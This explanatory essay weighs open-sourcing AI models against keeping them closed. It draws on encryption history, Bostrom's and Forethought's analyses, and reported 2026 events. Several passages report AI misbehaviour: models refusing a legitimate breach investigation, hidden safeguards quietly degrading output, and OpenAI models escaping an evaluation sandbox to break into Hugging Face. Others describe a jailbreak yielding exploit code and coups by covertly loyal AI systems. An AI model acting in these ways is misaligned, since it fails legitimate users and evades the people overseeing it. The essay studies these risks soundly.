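# Open-sourcing powerful technology to avoid single points of failure, and what it costs in security and control

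## What is a single point of failure, and what does open-sourcing change?

A single point of failure is a person, organisation or component whose failure alone makes a whole system fail. A company can become one if it alone holds a powerful technology and everyone else can use it only through the company's service. A common proposal for removing this weak point is to open-source the technology, which means publishing it so that anyone may copy, study and change it. Programmers argued about open-sourcing ordinary software for decades before people began arguing about open-sourcing artificial intelligence.

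Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, became a single point of failure on 12 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered it to cut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, although there had been no technical failure or theft. Americans lost access too because the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Businesses that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time, since the order bound Anthropic itself and the platforms could not get around it. The government later lifted the controls.

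The term comes from engineering. SNIA's *Single Point Of Failure*, an entry in a data-storage trade association's dictionary, defines it as one component or path whose failure would make the system inoperable. Whether a component fits that definition depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Anthropic's other models kept running on 12 June, so customers who could switch to one of them were only inconvenienced, while those who had built everything around Fable 5 had an outage. Six weeks later the phrase appeared in a policy dispute. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by 235 companies by the software developer Willison's (2026) count, warned that concentrating advanced AI behind a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". The plural fits because each provider is a single point of failure for the customers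 who depend on it.

### What a developer can lose

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access only through its own or a partner's servers. The developer has several things to protect, and a measure that protects one can harm another.

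Secrecy protects a technology only until others obtain it. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so its weights are worth stealing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is fairly weak reassurance, because a company might not notice or disclose a theft. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Instead of breaking into a machine, thieves can use social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people, on employees who already have the passwords.

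Integrity fails when someone alters the technology without permission. The alteration might be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. The harm falls mostly on users, who keep trusting the product without knowing it has changed. If the attacker alters a component that many others install, the attack reaches all of them. This is called a supply-chain attack.

Availability fails when people can no longer use the technology. Ordinary breakdowns cause this far more often than government orders, which are a rare cause. Ookla, a company that measures internet services, counted the days on which American users' complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot exceeded ten times that service's median. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them Claude's.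 Because the median covers the whole period, a service whose audience grew quickly would exceed that threshold more easily towards the end, so some of the rise may reflect more people complaining about similar faults.

Authority, the power to decide who uses the technology and how, can also be a single point of failure. Customers depend on a developer's decisions even if it keeps its secrets, ships an untampered product and never suffers an outage. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Fable 5 at its launch passed requests that its safeguards had flagged, including some on biology and cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Authority can also change hands without a change in ownership. Anthropic disagreed with the June directive but obeyed it, so for those weeks the US government could decide who used Fable 5 by commanding a single company.

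### From closed service to full open source

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Four arrangements cover most of the cases that matter for removing single points of failure.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Example |
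|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers from a model on someone else's servers | Weights, monitoring, usage rules, updates, the off switch | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Screened access | The same kind of service, for vetted users, with fewer restrictions | All of that, and the choice of users | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Open weights | A copy of the weights to run and modify | Training data and methods, future versions | DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss-120b |
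| Full open source | Weights, code and training data | Future work, its own publishing channel | Gaggle |

A closed service gives users little beyond its results. Every request passes through the developer's interface, so the developer can restrict users and filter inputs and outputs, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that full control gives providers a strong incentive to invest in a polished, continuously updated product.

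Under screened access, a developer gives chosen outsiders more capability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave an early model, Mythos Preview, to launch partners including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. The company now sells one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 as the version whose safeguards block or limit risky work, and Mythos 5.2 as the version for vetted security and biology researchers. Screening does not protect users from losing access. Mythos 5 was open only to a small group of vetted partners in June, and they lost access on the same evening as everybody else.

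Releasing a model's weights is the largest step, because the developer gives away a working copy and can no longer take the technology back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but copies on private disks remain. The host of a closed model can also fix it for everyone, while the publisher of open weights can only offer a new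 version and hope that people install it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Waiting therefore keeps both options open, which is a reason for caution even if the developer expects to release the model eventually. This reason is hardly decisive, since users bear the risks of a closed service while the developer waits.

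In exchange, users gain a copy that keeps working whatever happens to the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski call open weights a hedge that "no producer government can switch off". But users need hardware to run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, more than any single AI chip holds in memory. People who cannot afford the necessary hardware will rent the model from someone who can. They may then have several hosts to choose from instead of one, but they will still depend on a host.

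Open weights also leave users dependent on the original developer for the next model. Lin and colleagues warn that an organisation which builds on somebody else's releases reaches a "dead end" if those releases stop or move to worse terms. It can keep training the version it has, but it cannot rebuild the model with different data, because it never received the original training data. It also cannot be sure that the weights contain no backdoor, even if it runs them on machines cut off from the network.

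Full open source is meant to deal with this. In software, the term describes source code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. Many people, including Seger and colleagues, also call open-weight models "open source", but the stricter usage excludes models such as Meta's Llama, which have downloadable weights but a restrictive licence and no published training code. Lin and colleagues require every dataset and every computation that led to the weights to be public and free of proprietary dependencies, so that an outsider could in principle derive the model again. An outsider who finds objectionable training data can then remove it and retrain.

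Lin and colleagues separate openness, which concerns access, from sovereignty, which concerns control. A company that publishes nothing may have complete control of its models, and an outsider with every file may lack the computers and skill to use them. Their demonstration, Gaggle, is a family of models that sorts search results by relevance, and they did most of the work on a handful of processors. They consider it unrealistic to compete with the large laboratories in every area. If a frontier model were fully open-sourced, then, most recipients would be allowed to rebuild it but would lack the means to do so.

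### Opening the product and opening the organisation

All of these levels describe a product. The organisation behind it also has staff, internal messages, build systems (the machines that turn source code into the program people install) and signing keys (secrets used to mark software as coming from its true publisher). A company can publish its weights while keeping its offices, payroll and passwords private. An organisation could also let strangers read its internal discussions and learn who approves what, without ever publishing the product. Arguments for open technology often switch between these two kinds of openness, even though their security consequences differ.

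Even the most open project has to keep some secrets. If it published its signing key, or the password to the account from which users download its software, anyone could pass off an altered version as genuine. Even the strict test of Lin and colleagues, which covers data, code and configurations, does not require anyone to reveal credentials. Users therefore still rely on whoever holds these secrets. In open-source software that is often a maintainer, who can accept changes to a project and publish new versions.

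A developer with closed weights must stop intruders from stealing them or tampering with them. Publishing the weights removes the risk of theft, but an intruder in the publishing account can still replace the next version with a doctored one. People who already have a clean copy are safe until they update, and they can compare it with the new file if they think to. Tampering before the first release is worse because no clean copy exists for comparison.

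### The arithmetic of spreading a technology

Suppose *n* holders each have a complete copy of a technology, and each fails with probability *p* over some period, independently of the others. If failing means losing the copy or becoming unable to run it, the technology becomes unavailable only when all of them fail, which has probability *p*ⁿ. If failing means leaking the copy, one failure is enough to release the technology. The chance that all *n* holders keep it secret is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

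With *p* at 0.01, the two risks move apart very quickly:

| Holders | Chance that nobody can use it | Chance that it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 63.4% |

Spreading a technology helps availability and harms secrecy. In the middle rows, a second holder cuts the risk of total loss a hundredfold and roughly doubles the risk of a leak. Going from three holders to ten cuts the risk of total loss from one in a million to a figure too small to matter in practice, and more than triples the risk of a leak. If keeping the technology usable were the only aim, a few well-chosen custodians would achieve nearly all of it. Public release deliberately raises the chance of a leak to 1, so the case for it has to rest on other benefits, or on a judgement that the secret was not worth keeping.

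Using the same *p* for both columns is a simplification, since a custodian who is careless with backups may be careful with visitors. Authority to approve a use follows the same pattern as the leak column. If each holder may decide alone, a use goes ahead as soon as one of them allows it, so the most permissive holder sets the rule for all. Threshold approval, which requires consent from at least *k* of the *n* holders, can prevent this without returning to a single decision-maker.

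The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that failures are independent, and a probability as low as 10⁻²⁰ should itself raise suspicion. On 3 September 2026, three rival services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, had overlapping outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the providers identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail together from a shared cause. Ten copies of the same model are less independent than three rival services, because every copy starts with the same flaws.

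## Does wide release stop a small group from taking control?

Spreading copies of a technology protects people against losing it. Some advocates think wide release can also keep a small group from using the technology to rule everyone else. Something like this happened with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only its recipient can read it.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email and files. The US Senate was considering a bill that urged makers of communications equipment to ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages, and Zimmermann wanted the public to have strong encryption before the bill became law. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US export rules classed strong encryption as a munition, so in 1993 federal investigators began a criminal inquiry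 into whether Zimmermann had exported PGP without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

The export rules covered software in electronic form but not printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could lawfully mail abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

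The government had its own plan, the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Telephones containing the chip would encrypt calls strongly, but the government would hold a spare key for each one. Two agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury, would each keep half of every key, and investigators with legal authority could collect both halves and listen in. This was threshold approval with *k* and *n* both equal to two. It guarded against one dishonest official, but both agencies answered to the same president, so it offered little protection against a government that wanted to abuse the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could forge the data investigators needed to find the right key, and so use the chip's encryption while keeping investigators out. Hardly anyone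 outside government bought the telephones, and the plan was abandoned within a few years. In January 2000 the government relaxed the export rules for most consumer encryption and for published source code.

PGP deserves only part of the credit. American software companies feared losing foreign sales and lobbied hard against Clipper and the export rules. But Zimmermann's release did make the export rules pointless, because the government could not keep strong encryption from foreigners who already had it.

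Release suited encryption particularly well. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, so anyone with a copy had the whole benefit. It was also defensive, and users did not need to be as well equipped as the people spying on them. Adding one bit to a key takes the user almost no extra computation but doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A government with a thousand times as many computers as its rivals can therefore break keys only about ten bits longer, which is very little against the 128-bit keys that PGP used from 1992.

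Political power, unlike privacy, depends on how much of it others have. Citizens who can run a capable AI model may gain little protection from a ruler who runs a better one on far more chips. Advocates of releasing AI therefore also need to show that if everyone has it, nobody can use it to dominate the rest.

### OpenAI's promise and its retreat

OpenAI's founders tried to supply that step when they launched it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) quotes one of them, Elon Musk, as saying that if everyone has AI powers, no person or small set of people can have an AI superpower. His co-founder Sam Altman argued in the same interview that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as good people, who are the majority, together contain the few who are not. Altman was more afraid of a single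 AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or someone malicious got hold of it. He promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that the founders' private plans were more guarded. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world, with five people deciding how when that wasn't obvious. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Three weeks before the launch he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. This was a sensible precaution, but it left a handful of people in charge, although the project was meant to keep AI out of the hands of a few. Somebody has to decide what is too dangerous to publish,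 and whoever does so keeps some of the power that release would otherwise spread.

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the public argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing because he only wants to finish first. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join his team and give him a long lead, and he loses that lead if he publishes his work. Dr. Amoral can then download it and switch on the machine while Dr. Good is still testing, so under full openness the most careless person in the world decides when the AI is switched on.

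Alexander assumes that AI might go from harmless to superhuman very quickly, which he calls a "hard takeoff", and that such an AI would be difficult to control. He grants that OpenAI's plan makes most sense if progress is slow and control is easy, but he doubts that the danger OpenAI wants to prevent is serious. If AI improves slowly, he argues, the government will notice a company growing too powerful and break it up. If AI improves so quickly that its owner could defeat the US military before anyone reacted, he thinks it would be reckless to give the research to everyone, including people who would misuse it. His argument relies on the government to stop whoever is seizing power, so it doesn't cover the case where that person runs the government.

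The essay reached OpenAI within weeks. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces an exchange that came out in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Hassabis, a founder of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016 and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, answered that under a hard takeoff, open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that the company did not have to share the science. He still thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it attracted recruits.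 Musk agreed, replying "Yup" five minutes later.

Bostrom argues that if a developer can stop being open whenever it likes, its openness is not a credible commitment to share the most advanced systems. Those are the systems a monopolist would want. Publishing early and closing later may well be safer if Alexander is right about the race, but it removes the protection against a small group just when that protection would begin to matter. OpenAI has since partly returned to openness by releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, though it keeps its strongest models closed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), also by Alexander, lists the company among the signatories of Microsoft's open letter.

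### Capture against carelessness

Bostrom's paper is the fullest analysis of this trade-off. He separates the control problem (making an AI do what its designers intend) from the political problem (getting the people who command it to use it for the common good). He uses "openness" mainly to mean promptly publishing all source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, which is much more than publishing weights.

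Bostrom largely agrees with Musk on the political problem. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the front and any one of them is less likely to monopolise the benefits. But this closeness makes the control problem worse. Suppose a working AI needs six more months of work before its developers can control it. A developer with a two-year lead can stop to do that work and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead will fall behind. The same problem applies to safety measures that slow an AI down. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of its rivals can use it and stay in front.

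A larger field also makes it more likely that at least one team will refuse to wait for the safety work. If each team independently has a 5% chance of being willing to skip that work, the chance that at least one is willing is 23% with five teams and 92% with fifty. The teams could agree to pause together, but Bostrom points out that coordination gets harder as their number grows.

He also doubts that openness always works against small groups. In a footnote, he gives a simple model in which building an AI requires *k* key ideas. Each researcher has any given idea at a rate of *r* per year, so someone working alone for *y* years finds it with probability *p* = 1 − e⁻ʳʸ. A group of *n* researchers who share everything finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e⁻ʳⁿʸ. The lone researcher therefore finds all *k* ideas with probability *p*ᵏ and the group with probability *q*ᵏ, which makes the group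 (*q*/*p*)ᵏ times as likely to succeed.

Take *ry* = 0.1, which means that a researcher would find a given idea about once in ten such periods, and a group of ten:

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 to 1 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 to 1 |

If somebody publishes two of the three missing ideas, the group's chance of success rises by a factor of 2.5, from 25% to 63%, while the lone researcher's rises by a factor of about 110. If ten researchers never speak to each other, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is below 1% when three ideas are missing. When only one is missing, it is 63%, the same as for the group, so working together helps only when more than one idea is missing.

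Bostrom concludes that openness could raise the chance that a small group will take control of the future if enough computing power already exists and only a final idea is missing. He calls this model too simple to be realistic, and its most questionable assumption is that ideas are all anyone needs. Still, it shows that "small group" can mean two different things. Musk worried about the leaders of a dominant company, and openness takes away some of their lead. But openness also improves the odds that a few unknown people, whom nobody is watching, will take control.

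Bostrom is more doubtful about Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain a bad one. Competition among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them, he argues, so competition among AIs need not protect people either. The AIs might also share a flaw, because openness encourages developers to build on the same code. And in a world of many independent powers, nobody may be able to stop the spread of a weapon that is cheap to make and expensive to defend against. Bostrom thinks such a world might need a "singleton", his word for a single coordinated decision-maker at the top, and openness makes one less likely. Many people's wishes could shape a singleton, so it need not be a dictatorship, but this will do little to reassure someone who fears that a small group will take control.

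From a long-term perspective, he thinks the political effects of openness are negative on balance, and that losing the option to pause is another important drawback. He accepts that people who care mostly about those alive today could reasonably conclude the opposite. A close race makes it more likely that the benefits will be widely shared, and for any one person, getting some share of an enormously rich future matters far more than how large that share is.

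### How a small group might do it

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use AI to take control. Their report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They consider systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They think the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage a coup. The report sets out three routes to a coup, and release affects each differently.

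One way for a small group to take control is to build an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A ruler who replaced them with obedient machines would no longer need their cooperation. In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

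Releasing the underlying model would not restore the soldiers' power to refuse, and it might make this route easier for a government. Forethought recommends contracts that let AI companies and governments veto each other's most dangerous projects, but a government that can download a capable model and retrain it to obey doesn't need the company's consent. It is uncertain how much protection this would remove. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 directive although it disagreed with it, which suggests that a company's veto might not last long against a determined government. The veto also wouldn't help if the company's own chief executive were planning the coup.

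A small group could also take control through AI systems that are secretly loyal to it. A chief executive who had replaced human researchers with AI could order those systems to make the next generation covertly loyal to the executive. Each generation could then pass that loyalty to the next, eventually including the systems that control weapons. Publishing the weights lets outsiders inspect the models, although they may miss a well-hidden loyalty. Release can also keep other projects strong enough to check the leader's work. Forethought warns that if one project is far ahead, nobody else has the expertise to audit it, and it becomes a single point of failure for the army and government that depend on it.

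Those benefits shrink if everyone builds on the same release. Forethought recommends that armies buy from several suppliers, but adds that this achieves little if all the suppliers use AI from one project, because that project could subvert all their products. A very popular open model could create the same problem. Even if ten contractors adapted it differently, their products might all still be loyal to whoever first trained it.

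The remaining route, which Musk's argument addresses, is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Forethought agrees with him to a point. If everyone had the same powerful capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. But developers use their models internally for months before they release them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and begin to use it for their own ends. Publishing the company's older models would do very little to stop them.

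A delay of a few months could matter much more once AI does most of the work of improving AI, because an open model can stay the same number of months behind the leader and still fall much further behind in what it can do. Forethought reports Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months after full automation would bring as much progress as three ordinary years, from better software alone. If that happened, an open model that started six months behind and kept improving at the old pace would end those four months more than three years' progress behind. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the estimate is one researcher's judgement about something that has never happened.

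A developer could close the gap by publishing every model as soon as it finished training, but then it couldn't test the finished model before outsiders had it. A more basic problem is that publication is voluntary, and an executive who planned to seize power with a new model would not release it. Voluntary release can keep honest developers from drifting into dominance, but someone else would have to force a dishonest developer to release its models.

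Forethought therefore does not recommend publishing everything. It would make most abilities in strategy and persuasion public, because they do little harm when everyone has them. It would give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, put several government bodies in charge of military research, and share the ability to automate AI research with employees and outside auditors. It thinks the worst arrangement is for only one actor to have access to a dangerous capability. But all of these measures need someone with the authority to enforce them against the project's most senior people.

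### Who has the computers?

In 2015 and 2016, people mostly argued as if knowing how to build AI would be enough to build it. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they could not yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers were useful but less important. In a public reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) dates its change of mind to early 2017, when the founders realised that they would need vast amounts of computing power. They had first planned to raise $100 million in total, but now expected to need billions of dollars a year.

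Alexander has revised his own view for the same reason. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* he explains that he and other critics opposed OpenAI's original plan because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier laboratory. In practice, people with an open-weight model can retrain it for particular purposes, as he says when he discusses hackers, but they usually cannot afford to train its successor. He therefore slightly overstates the case when he says they can use the model but not improve on it. He is now neutral about open weights and estimates that the best closed models lead the best open one by about six months.

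This makes Dr. Amoral less frightening, because a download no longer gives him everything he needs to win the race. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, warned that anyone "with enough computational power" could run the released code of a very advanced AI, and most people now lack the computing power to run a model as large as Kimi K3. The same limit weakens Musk's argument just as much. OpenAI's Greg Brockman wrote in March 2016 that many agents could keep a bad actor in check if they had "about the same capabilities", but people with identical weights can still have very unequal capabilities.

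With more computing power, a group can run more copies of a model and have each copy work longer on a problem. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 20% to about 80% when given more computing power per answer. A group that owned most of the chips could therefore publish its best model and keep most of the advantage. Forethought similarly warns that a few people could have exclusive access in practice, even to a shared model, if they controlled the computing power needed to get the best out of it.

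Catching up gets cheaper over time, which partly answers this objection. Forethought cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls by two-thirds each year, while the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 2.5. If training cost depends only on computing power, followers could reproduce a model that costs $1 billion today for about $110 million in two years. By then a new frontier model would cost over $6 billion. Followers can therefore afford to keep competing, but always with an older model. If the model's weights are open, they don't have to spend the $110 million and pay only to run the model.

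Bostrom gave a better reply before the objection became common. Checking a would-be ruler requires only enough independent organisations with serious computing power and a model good enough to use on it, not a data centre for every citizen. Bostrom thought a single company or small group was much more likely to stumble on a decisive algorithm than to acquire most of the world's computers. Computing power is spread over many countries, money can buy it, and governments can partly control it. If everybody has the algorithms, influence over AI will roughly follow existing wealth and political power instead of going to whichever laboratory makes a lucky discovery. This falls far short of the AI powers for everyone that Musk described, but it would make it harder for one company to take control.

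Bostrom's premise was stronger when he wrote than it is now. Forethought mentions the Stargate project, a $500 billion plan to build twenty data centres, and very few organisations can spend that much. But it also counts more than twenty groups that have trained models at near-frontier cost since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Forethought still expects the number of leading groups to shrink, because costs are rising and governments may merge the top projects.

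The protection his reply describes is also stronger against companies than against governments. If influence follows existing power, a head of state who can requisition data centres benefits greatly from open algorithms, and Forethought considers heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup. Other countries might have enough computers to resist foreign rule. The leader's own citizens would have to rely on courts, legislatures and soldiers who can still refuse an order.

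## What happens when one provider withdraws or refuses its service?

People who have their own copy of a model can keep using it when its provider cannot or will not serve them. This benefit is more modest than restraining a would-be ruler, but it is easier to judge because Anthropic's customers went without service in two different ways in the summer of 2026. In June the company switched off its best models after an order from the US government. In July its models refused to help with much of a customer's investigation of a break-in.

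### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A government order reached the company at 5:21 pm that Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

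iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick justified his ban by citing an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He did not explain what those users might do with the models, and the ban also covered citizens of friendly countries. Anthropic inferred from what officials told it that they acted because they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

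Anthropic complied, but objected to recalling such a widely used product over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this to happen through a transparent process set out in law. When the company later repeated Amazon's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting the order lifted, but within two days more than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting the company.

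The order's legal basis was also shaky. Export rules restrict the release of technology, and someone who asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). These doubts did little to help customers, because a lawsuit takes far longer than switching off a model.

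Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, while the newest ones came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the public lost access to a model it had used for three days.

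Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead, so customers who had built something on Fable 5 in its first three days had to check whether it still worked. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards.

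### The investigation that closed models refused

Between 9 and 13 July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main download site for open-weight models. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. They had left their test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills, for which OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI, alerted the company to the intrusion. The company then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which required an AI model to analyse large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face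 complained that providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They estimate that this took hours instead of days. The log, which contained references to stolen credentials, did not have to leave the company.

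Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so it had a commercial reason to tell this story. In an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised these models for letting his team work "without asking anyone's permission". The company also hasn't published how much time it lost to the refusals. But the basic account is believable, because other security teams have run into the same problem.

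Fable's stricter classifier was about two weeks old when Hugging Face tried to use the model. The classifier may have made the refusals more likely, but it can't fully explain them because Opus also refused. If it did contribute, the government's attempt to keep Fable away from attackers also kept Hugging Face from using the model just after the company had been attacked.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American companies had no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models perform. This goes too far, because an unrestricted hosted model would also help attackers, and the break-in showed what capable models can do when their refusals are reduced. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an emergency, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

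### What a downloaded model secures

Two days after the June order, the security engineer Niels Provos (2026) argued in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* that a closed model should never be part of a system's trusted core, the components on which everything else relies. Even a provider acting in good faith can change the model's price, behaviour or refusals, and an order can remove the model altogether, all without any change to the customer's own software. Provos is less worried about using closed models to write code, because programmers keep the code and can review it. He is most worried about products that call a closed model every time somebody uses them, since they stop working if the model becomes unavailable.

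An order like the one in June would not have disabled a downloaded model. US export rules exempt software that is already widely available, according to Harvard Law Review, and no company could switch off the copies on other people's disks. This protection begins only when the developer publishes the weights. Until then, the government may have a stronger legal case against a developer who wants to send weights abroad than against one whose model answers foreigners' questions, because handing over weights probably counts as releasing technology.

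A downloaded model also stays the same until its user replaces it. A provider can change how a hosted model behaves, as happened with Fable 5 even before the June order. According to Provos, Anthropic disclosed at launch that hidden safeguards would make Fable less effective, without notice, for people who appeared to be developing frontier language models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it changed course within days and now visibly passes such requests to an Opus model. Provos compares the original plan to a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that secretly produces faulty output when given a rival compiler. He can't prove that the safeguards ever spoiled his own work, but he kept Fable away from important code because they might have quietly made it worse.

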